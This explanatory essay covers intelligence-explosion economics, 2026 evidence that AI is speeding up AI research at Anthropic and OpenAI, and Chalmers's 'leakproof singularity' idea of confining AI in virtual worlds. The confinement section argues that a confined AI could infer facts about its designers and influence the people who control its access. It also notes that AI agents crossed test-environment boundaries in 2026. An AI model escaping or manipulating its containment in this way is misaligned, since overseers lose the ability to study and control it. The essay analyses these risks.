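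Nobody has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the second condition from METR's time horizons. If tasks become rarer with length in a certain regular pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. After removing the part of the trend that came from bigger training runs, this gives a return of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. So the supply of artificial labour looks like the tighter constraint.

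Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their ranges of uncertainty. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and that the data can't support a precise estimate. The outcome depended most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for that rate led to an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

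The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle. It also counts machines with better judgement than any human about what to try next only as more efficient at that task.

### Experiments that thinking can't replace

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which requires chips that thinking alone can't produce. A million artificial researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting to run experiments, or they might choose and design their experiments so well that they need far fewer.

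Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that researchers and chips are equally important and the number of chips is fixed. If σ is 2, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand multiplies research effort by about 266. If σ is 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double research effort, and neither does multiplying the number of researchers by a million.

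Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that $a + b$ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, chips cap research effort, and growth can explode only if $b$ alone exceeds 1. If $b$ did exceed 1, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

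They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a firm that can easily replace staff with computing will buy much more computing per employee. The 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, so an explosion would be possible.

But a laboratory may care about how many experiments it can run at nearly the size of its best model, and each of these uses more computing as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu took this into account, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

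Both results come from the same history, in which the firms spent a shrinking share of their money on staff. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so if the inputs are people and computing, the firms were replacing people with computing as people became relatively expensive. But an experiment at the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, so if the inputs are people and frontier experiments, the firms were spending more on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

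Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, and the change was huge. The second assumes that research computing was a third of training computing for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction would do no harm if the true fraction were constant, but Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The definitions may differ, but it is hard to be confident that the fraction was always a third.

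Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms might reduce the compute each experiment needs. On Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also improve the frontier model, so the laboratory can run no more experiments at frontier scale than before. It would help if AI systems got better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were enough, the laboratory could run a thousand times as many. The crux is therefore whether AI systems can make such predictions reliably, which a laboratory could test by checking how often its AI's predictions from small runs hold up in large ones.

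Evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues favours the sceptics. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run, and only a factor of about 2.6 from changes whose benefit does not. If most algorithmic progress is useful only with ever larger runs, a self-improvement process confined to today's chips could find brilliant algorithms and gain little from them.

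Time is also a constraint, as it was for the speed explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model the delay before a better AI leads to better research. Training a model from scratch takes months.

### What the companies counted in 2026

The estimates of $r$ describe research done mostly by people. By 2026 the companies had begun to publish figures on research done by AI. Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they took, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.

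That is a steep rise, but we can infer little from it about the speed of research. Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco,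 2026). The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028, but it admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026).

Agent-workdays measure input, like hours at a desk. OpenAI had also said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company presumably wouldn't devote that much computing to something useless, but neither figure measures how much sooner the next model will arrive. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

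In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The test covered only two questions, and stronger models have come out since, but the results fit the worry that AI's judgement about research will lag behind its programming.

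Anthropic reports a more favourable result on judgement. In its comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Choosing well at a single point in a project is easier than running the whole project, so the two results are compatible.

### How much faster the staff think they are

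Anthropic also surveyed its employees for Mythos Preview, and they reported being about four times as productive with Claude as without it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Even an accurate answer would be hard to interpret. A programmer who works four times as fast still waits for experiments, so the company as a whole speeds up by less. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. It reads a model from the AI Futures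 Project as implying about eight times. These figures differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about how much a shortage of computing power would slow fast researchers, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Counting progress directly avoids having to convert one speed-up into another. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached it, and it invited METR to check. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff and published their findings on 5 November.

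By one estimate, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

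The choice of scale is less of a problem here than usual, because Epoch's index rises by roughly equal amounts each time the computing power behind a model doubles. A steeper line therefore means a higher percentage growth rate in something like effective computing, and this growth rate is what rises when $a + b$ is greater than 1.

The estimate relies partly on three models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. People who saw no acceleration in September couldn't have seen this data, which may explain some of the disagreement.

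METR was confident that the extra speed did not come from training runs growing faster than before. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the contributions add up, then without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI still contributed mostly by assisting people, and fully autonomous work played a small part.

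The public can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves everybody else relying on METR's judgement.

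METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder ones. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, but it was not confident, because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review.

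The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. McCandlish replied that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

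### Whether the process sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't settle the argument about an explosion. Anthropic was also using more computing power to run its models on research, and a company that keeps adding inputs can speed up while its returns remain below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and computing stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their test multiplies three quantities:

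1. the return to research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year;
2. the gain in capability from more efficient software, which they put at about 6.5 points on Epoch's index per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency;
3. the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured well.

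The product has to exceed 1, so the third quantity must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt, and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9 per cent per point, because $1.09^{16} \approx 4$. They think the fourfold figure is probably much too high. On this evidence the process was not sustaining itself, although they expected the return per point to be rising.

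An average over 16 points could hide such a rise. In the informal Slack polls that METR reported, Anthropic staff put the benefit of the latest internal model at about twelvefold, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15 per cent per point, productivity doubles in five points, so if the newer model is less than five points ahead, the answers would put Anthropic above the threshold. But METR called the polls very weak evidence, and an individual employee's productivity rises more than the company's research effort, which also depends on running experiments. The polls therefore can't establish or rule out the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described.

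Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief, because some parts of AI development have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. AI systems may finish such tasks quickly and then slow to the pace of the parts they are bad at. The acceleration might also stay within programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, since AI systems could keep improving AI through that work alone.

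The condition also understates the potential for acceleration, because it assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed. A company with a better model earns more, so it can buy more chips and data and run more experiments. This feedback loop could accelerate AI progress even if software improvements alone would not. The acceleration would be slower because it requires building factories and power stations, which makes it closer to the gradual explosion that Thorstad set aside.

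### The measurement that would decide it

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an explosion in advance. But much of the missing evidence is ordinary data that companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

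The crucial quantity is how much more research progress a gain in AI capability produces, and a company could measure it more directly with an experiment. It could give similar research teams the same budget for experiments, randomly assign them an older or a newer model, and compare after a few months how far each team had cut the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Varying the number of artificial researchers and the experiment budget separately would show how well one replaces the other, which researchers could not determine from 27 observations of company spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

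The experiment would have to be repeated with each new generation of models, because a return above the threshold today might fall below it once the easy improvements are gone. Companies could also time the doublings. If the first takes a year, the third takes about 8.5 months when $a + b$ is 1.25 and about 17 months when it is 0.75. Three doublings would be enough to tell these cases apart if the company held its chips and staff constant or could correct for their growth. At the rate of efficiency progress in Tadepalli's baseline, three doublings would take a little over two years.

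## An intelligence explosion inside a virtual world we build

A company that wanted to time its software doublings would have to hold its stock of chips constant. In a virtual world, which is a simulated environment running on a host computer, the stock is already fixed because the inhabitants can't add chips to the host without outside help. Chalmers suggested creating AI and AI+ in virtual worlds before giving them access to ours. His reason was safety, but the host's limits would also affect how far an explosion could go. Hutter calls the AI systems in a virtual world *insiders* and the people who watch from the ordinary world *outsiders*.

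### The leakproof singularity

An AI with a robot body would share a physical environment with people, and Chalmers thought it might compete with them for space and energy and could physically harm them. In a virtual world, it could act freely without acting directly on ours, and people could study its behaviour in many different environments before deciding whether to trust it. Ideally, the whole process from AI to AI++ would take place in a virtual world from which nothing could get out. Chalmers called this a *leakproof singularity*.

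Chalmers presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, lists the four rules from the talk: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave the simulated world.) Chalmers also thought at the time that simulated evolution, which requires a simulated world, was the most promising route to AI.

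But in his paper he concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, and at the very least they have to observe it.
2. Observation carries information out of the virtual world and into ours.
3. People control how much access the AI gets, and what they observe can influence their decisions.
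4. An AI that understood people well enough could therefore influence how much access it gets.
5. To prevent this, people would also have to keep information about themselves from getting in.
6. But people designed the world, and its design gives an intelligent observer some information about the designers.

The last step is the hardest to avoid. Outsiders can refuse to talk to the insiders and withhold all human texts, but they can't build a world without making choices about it. They can only try to limit its quirks. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence might still find hints nobody knew were there, and that confining one against its will is almost certainly impossible.

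Less intelligent systems would find it harder to infer much from such hints, so Chalmers thought the prospects were better for early AI and AI+. He expected at least an initial period in which people could watch these systems without giving them control over our world. Even an imperfect virtual world would almost certainly be safer than starting with robots. The early stages also carry risk, since AI agents crossed the boundaries of test environments in 2026. Those incidents show that ordinary containment can fail. They don't test Chalmers's proposal, though, because developers had trained the agents on huge amounts of human text, which breaks the rule against external input before the test begins.

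Outsiders could reduce the leak by observing less. In his later reply to critics, Chalmers says the greatest danger comes from observed simulations. He imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of worlds unattended and only collect statistics at the end. In the extreme case, outsiders would read only a single yes-or-no answer. Very little could leak through one answer, but it would tell them almost nothing about whether the insiders were benign, which was the main reason for watching.

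The rule against input has a similar drawback. Chalmers also advises giving AI values that are friendly to people, and it is hard to teach a system to care about people without telling it anything about them. Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's post, made a related objection. He expected an intelligence that evolved in isolation to be too alien for much interaction and to see people as its jailers, while one that grew up in contact with people might feel some affection for its "dimwitted parents". Human contact doesn't guarantee affection, but Budden is right that isolation has drawbacks, so a sealed world is better suited to testing what an AI can do than to teaching it what people want.

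Chalmers and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about what to do after a successful test. Yampolskiy thought people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers answered that somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign. He proposed removing the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication and later giving the systems physical connections to our world and access to their own code. He suggested the time to decide might come when insiders start to design systems as intelligent as themselves.

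### Two ways to build the world

The designers could make the insiders out of the simulated world's own physics, by simulating matter in enough detail for brains or computers built from it to work. The minds would then be part of the simulated world, as ours seem to be part of this one. Chalmers warns that this would take enormous processing power, both for the physical world and for the microphysics of each brain. Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, cites estimates of the computing power needed to run one human brain in real time, ranging from about 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, with 10¹⁶ as a common middle figure. The highest estimates are for detailed emulation, so a host that could run a billion minds at the middle figure might be able to run only one in full detail, not counting the computing power needed to simulate its surroundings. Chalmers later added that a simulation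 can be humanlike without reproducing every detail of a brain.

The alternative is to give the world a simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, as many virtual worlds already do. This takes much less computation. Chalmers (1990) describes how such a world would look to its insiders in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*. They discover the laws of their physical world, but those laws don't govern their own behaviour. An insider who looks inside a head finds "an empty box", where the physical causes of behaviour seem to stop. The insiders would probably conclude that their minds are immaterial and act on the physical world from outside it, as Descartes believed.

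They would be more or less right. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality*, an interview about his book *Reality+*, Chalmers says that a Descartes who grew up inside Minecraft would be right that his mind is outside the physical world around him. The insiders would be wrong only if they thought their minds were supernatural, since from the host's side both the minds and the world are ordinary computation. The philosopher Richard Brown pointed out that the same would happen if the insiders weren't conscious. Chalmers agreed and suggested calling the view *process dualism*, because it separates two kinds of process and leaves open whether either involves consciousness.

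The empty box is a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because insiders can't study their own brains or build better ones if they have none. They might build computers out of the simulated matter and develop AI on them, but then the host has to simulate the computers' physics, which brings back the computational burden of the first design. Otherwise the outsiders have to give the insiders some special way to inspect and reprogram their own minds.

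| | Minds made of simulated physics | Minds run separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the host | enormous | much lower |
| What insiders find in their heads | working brains | nothing |
| How insiders could improve their own minds | by studying and altering their brains | only through special access |
| Signs that somebody designed the world | few, if the physics is consistent | behaviour without a physical cause |

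The last row matters for Chalmers's leakproof ideal, though his comparison does not include it. An empty head is a very large quirk of design. Special access would be an even larger one, because an insider who can edit the program that runs its mind knows that its mind is a program. The less demanding design is therefore harder to keep leakproof, and harder still once the insiders have the access they need for an explosion.

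### The host's ceiling

Chalmers observes that the speed and capacity of AI in a virtual world depend on the host, so any amplification inside will be limited. He doesn't work out how the limit would operate, and the following calculation is an extension of his remark. Suppose the host performs $H$ operations a second. Simulating one second of the world takes $E$ host operations for everything except the insiders' computers. Those computers perform $C$ operations per simulated second, and each of these costs the host $k$ operations. The number of simulated seconds that pass in one host second is then

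$$s = \frac{H}{E + kC}.$$

If the insiders' computers already account for nearly all of the load, doubling their power halves $s$. Ten doublings multiply the power by 1,024, so the world runs about 1,000 times slower as seen from outside. Insiders notice nothing, because their clocks and thoughts slow down by the same factor. The table compares this world with one in which the computers account for only 1 per cent of the load at first. Both start at the same pace as ours.

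| Doublings of the insiders' computing | Host time per simulated year, computers nearly all of the load | Host time per simulated year, computers 1% of the load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 | 32 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1,024 years | 11 years |
| 20 | about 1 million years | about 10,500 years |

The second world's early doublings come easily because the host was using most of its capacity for other things. But the insiders' computing per host second can never exceed $H/k$, which in this example allows at most a hundredfold rise, however many faster machines they build.

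Under these conditions, the four-year speed explosion looks very different from inside and outside the simulation. Suppose its designers run on simulated computers that make up nearly all of the host's load. By the insiders' calendar, each doubling takes half as long as the last. For outsiders, the second interval covers half as much simulated time as the first but runs at half the pace, so it also takes two years, as does every later interval. The outsiders therefore never see the end of the insiders' fourth year, and the host does exactly as much work as before.

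Better algorithms, unlike more hardware, do not require more computing from the host. If insiders find a learning program that needs half as much computing, their existing machines can run twice as many AI researchers. They can therefore keep improving their software even when the host cannot support more hardware. A virtual world with a fixed host is like a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, so growth in software would accelerate only if the returns to research were above the threshold.

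Hutter, by contrast, says that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources seems implausible "even with algorithmic improvements", but he offers little argument for this. The published estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold, so they don't settle the question in his favour. His claim would be easier to defend if he meant only that the improvement must eventually stop, because any computer has a best program it can run. But nobody knows how far above the human level that program would be.

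Chalmers thought the limited amplification might be an advantage for safety, because people could examine early AI systems without worrying about an explosion. But the host's limits justify this confidence only for hardware, and a better algorithm could still surprise outsiders who relied on them. Outsiders would be safer relying on their control of the simulation's speed. If they ran the world at a thousandth of normal speed, a software explosion that took ten years inside would take ten thousand years outside.

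Because of the factor $k$, the first design also seems a poor choice for getting work done. A simulated transistor contains many simulated atoms, so one operation on an insider's computer might easily take the host a million operations. The insiders' machines could then do at most a millionth of the work that the host could do directly. Outsiders who wanted only the results would need far less computation if they ran the AI on the host itself. The extra computation makes sense if the purpose is to study the insiders or to keep them away from the host.

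### What each side would see

The ceiling disappears if somebody keeps improving the host. Hutter considers two ways this could happen. In an *inward* explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers until no arrangement of it could compute more. In an *outward* explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but take up more and more matter.

During an inward explosion, outsiders would at first see a society living faster than theirs. They could record events and watch them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. A world that runs a thousand times as fast as ours produces about 2.7 years of events in one of our days. Eventually the recording equipment would be too slow as well, and outsiders could measure only crude statistical properties. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, so an increasingly efficient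 society might look more and more like noise. He doubts that outsiders would still recognise intelligence in it.

An outward explosion would be much more dangerous for the outsiders, because they would soon be competing with the insiders' computers for matter. Hutter thinks their only option would probably be to flee, which wouldn't work for long because the expansion might approach the speed of light.

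If the extra computing speeds up everything in the insiders' world equally, they can't tell unless they can see out, in which case our world appears to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, an infinite future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside, and they would see our world slow to a stop. Hutter notes that this is the reverse of falling into a black hole, where an astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time of her own but a distant observer never sees her disappear. A speed explosion on a fixed host does resemble the fall into a black hole, because the insiders finish in four years of their own time but outsiders never see them finish.

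If the extra computing goes into adding more insiders, each insider has no more computing than before, and no individual becomes far more intelligent. The society as a whole might become so, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is. He concludes that an explosion might happen without anybody being able to observe it, and asks in what sense it would then have happened.

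Chalmers was more inclined to think that both insiders and outsiders would notice. Even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, and an outward one would involve either some contact with outsiders or their sudden death. Insiders would probably have some unaccelerated process for comparison. Better algorithms would also change what they could think, not just how fast they thought it. This last point seems decisive against the strongest version of Hutter's worry. An insider who can suddenly prove theorems she had failed to prove for years has evidence of greater intelligence, even if all the clocks in her world agree. Hutter's argument works much better for a pure speed explosion.

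In Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a sharp boundary beyond which outsiders cannot understand the faster society. He compared outsiders to foragers living beside farmers, or farmers living near industrial cities, for whom the faster change on the other side gradually became harder to understand as it sped up. He also thought the faster society might not take everything. Farmers quickly displaced foragers from good land, but farming has survived many doublings of the industrial economy because industry needs much less land. If the insiders need ever more matter and energy, however, outsiders are in the position of the foragers. Hanson's comparison is also between groups of people with similar minds, so it may understate how hard a much more intelligent society would be to follow.

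### Accelerated civilisations

Chalmers wanted virtual worlds mainly for safety, while Spigler wants them for speed. A fast AI in our world would spend most of its time waiting for its slow surroundings, so he proposes speeding those up too. Developers already do this on a small scale. Programs that learn to play Atari games can go through thousands of frames a second on a desktop computer, while people play at 15 to 60.

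Spigler extends the idea to whole societies of AI systems that work on science and technology, including the technology of their own host. If they could make the host faster, they could live faster and speed it up again, until civilisations lasting thousands or millions of years passed in a short time outside. He calls this a *temporal singularity*, which is in effect a speed explosion for an entire civilisation.

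He estimates that starting would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations a second. If each mind needs 10¹⁶, the lower figure would be enough to run a hundred insiders at our pace or ten insiders ten times as fast. The upper figure would be enough to run a hundred insiders a thousand times as fast. If Moore's law continued, he wrote, the leading supercomputer would become powerful enough between 2020 and 2040, and a home workstation between 2055 and 2075.

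These figures assume that simulating the environment takes almost no computing power, which fits the design with separately running minds. They also count only the power needed to run the minds, not the work of creating them. They are best read as a lower bound for a small research group in a simple world, not as an estimate for a civilisation. Spigler's case for growth depends on the outside world. The insiders can design a faster host, but somebody outside has to manufacture it, and no simulation can shorten the time that takes. He accepts that this may limit both the maximum speed and how quickly it can rise.

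### Whether discoveries would carry over

A simulated civilisation that lived through a million years in an afternoon would be of little use to outsiders if its discoveries were true only in its own world. Chalmers gives a small example in the Future of Life Institute interview. He once met some philosopher friends in Bigscreen, a virtual-reality app, where they tried to work out the laws of physics by throwing virtual tomatoes. They worked out a few, but those laws described Bigscreen and couldn't be used to predict how a real tomato would fly.

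Hutter expects that insiders couldn't discover new physics, and that those who knew the program behind their world would already have their theory of everything. Their experiments can reveal only what the designers put into the simulation and what follows from it. Those consequences can still be valuable, because people often know the basic laws without being able to work out what they imply. Insiders could find new drugs or materials that would work here if the simulation contains an accurate model of molecules, but not if it contains only simple blocks that stack.

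Mathematics discovered in a virtual world also holds in ours, because a valid proof doesn't depend on physics. Spigler expects mathematics, computer science and philosophy to benefit most, since they need little outside data. Better learning algorithms can carry over too, but one that has succeeded only in a simple world may rely on features that ours doesn't have. Such an algorithm might score badly on Hutter's measure of intelligence.

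For most other subjects, Spigler proposes alternating between the two worlds. Insiders do the theoretical work quickly, then outsiders build prototypes, run experiments and send the results back in to start the next cycle. Suppose a project takes nine months of thought and three months of experiments. If the insiders think ten times as fast, the project takes 3.9 months instead of twelve, and no increase in their speed can bring it below the three months the experiments take. At a million times our speed, the insiders would finish thinking in about 24 seconds and then wait 250,000 of their own years for the results, unless somebody paused their world.

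Each cycle also carries information in both directions, so the arrangement can't be leakproof. Spigler recognizes that the insiders need detailed knowledge of our world to do research that is useful to us, and that this knowledge may let them work out that their world is a simulation. Deceiving them perfectly might require a perfect simulation of our physics, which would be impractical with current technology. He suggests that deceiving them may not be necessary, but then the outsiders again have to contain systems that know about them.

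So a virtual world that keeps out information about ours is suited mainly to abstract work. AI research consists largely of such work and of experiments on computers, and insiders could do both. An explosion in AI software could therefore take place even in a world whose chemistry was useless. Whether the resulting systems would be safe or capable outside is harder to predict, since they would have been tested on the virtual world's problems and temptations, which might be unlike ours.

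### Switching it off

Outsiders who didn't like what they saw could turn off the host. Chalmers thinks this may be out of the question, because if the insiders are conscious it would be "a form of genocide". He recommends leaving them in isolation, slowing their clock and working on different systems in other worlds. Budden had objected to an apparently harsher line in the 2009 talk, about terminating undesirable intelligences, and called the whole idea of caging minds repugnant. Wood replied that any method of building advanced AI would raise the same unease, and saw it as a reason to think more carefully rather than to stop.

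People disagree about whether insiders would be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He doubts that a system could match human behaviour without being conscious. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is less convinced, and argues in *Simulation Scenarios* (2025) that some of the main reasons for thinking that the material doesn't matter are not good ones. His argument leaves open whether simulated beings are conscious, so switching them off could still be wrong. Chalmers also allows that beings without consciousness might still have some moral status, though a lesser one, because they can reason and plan.

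Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that the neuroscientist and ethicist Anders Sandberg became interested in the question when he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided that it mattered less than the bacteria under his shoes, whose metabolic networks were more complex, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the moral problems of copying brains into software. According to the bioethics site BioEdge, he argues that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it would be wrong to do the same to the corresponding emulation. He warns that this could leave researchers responsible for many emulated "patients" who use resources without helping the research.

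Hutter expects attitudes to move in the opposite direction. Insiders would be easy to copy, and he thinks their lives will be valued less as a result, just as cheap machines lowered the value of physical labour. It might then become acceptable to freeze, modify or kill AI systems when backups exist. This forecast is plausible, but how easily somebody can be replaced doesn't determine how much their life matters to them. Backups do matter in another way. If outsiders save the complete state of a world and restart it later, the insiders lose no memories and notice no gap, so stopping the world is closer to putting them to sleep than to killing them. That defence fails if nobody restarts the world, or if the backup is a day old and the insiders lose a day of their lives.

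Slowing the clock seems easier to defend, and it also greatly eases Sandberg's resource problem. If each insider needs 10¹⁶ operations a second to live at our pace, a hundred need 10¹⁸. At a thousandth of that pace, the hundred together need only 10¹⁵, a tenth of what one needs at full speed, and their days would feel the same to them. But an insider with fifty years left to live would need the host to last 50,000 years, and slowing a world until its host breaks down also ends it, though less obviously. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has also raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time. Such a right would matter little to insiders who know nothing of our world, but a great deal to those who have friends or work in it.

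Most of these problems begin when somebody starts the simulation. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* recommends planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create, and Chalmers says that people shouldn't indiscriminately create conscious simulated beings and turn them off. Anyone who builds a world to watch AI+ develop in it should therefore expect to keep it running, at least slowly, even if the experiment goes badly.

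## If our own world is a simulation

Insiders in a world with consistent physics might never find out that anybody built it, and we could be in that position. If civilisations that go through an intelligence explosion tend to build many virtual worlds, insiders could outnumber everybody else, and we would probably be among them. In that case, an intelligence explosion would already have happened in the world where ours was built.

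### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom set out the simulation argument in a 2003 paper. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which a civilisation simulates its own past in detail, including the minds of the people who lived then. The argument doesn't conclude that we live in one. It concludes that at least one of three claims is true, which Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, states roughly as follows:

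1. The human species will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it could run such simulations.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many of them.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

A formula connects the three. Let $f_p$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that go on to reach the posthuman stage, $f_I$ the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and $N$ the average number that each of these runs. For every original history there are then $f_p f_I N$ simulated ones on average. If both kinds of history contain equally many people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

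$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p f_I N}{f_p f_I N + 1}.$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of civilisations reach the posthuman stage, 1 per cent of those run simulations, and each runs a million. The product is 100, so 100 out of every 101 people, or about 99 per cent, are simulated. For only 1 per cent of people to be simulated, with the same million simulations, the product of the two fractions, $f_p f_I$, would have to be about one in a hundred million. At least one of the fractions would then be about one in ten thousand or less, which is roughly what the first two alternatives claim.

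*The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2018) repeats a conservative estimate that a single computer could simulate the whole history of humankind a million times every second. Simulating a hundred billion lives of fifty years, at 10¹⁶ operations a second for each brain, would take about 1.6 × 10³⁶ operations. Bostrom's example is a computer with the mass of a planet, which might perform 10⁴² operations a second. The estimate includes only the brains, so it assumes that simulating their surroundings would take very little computation.

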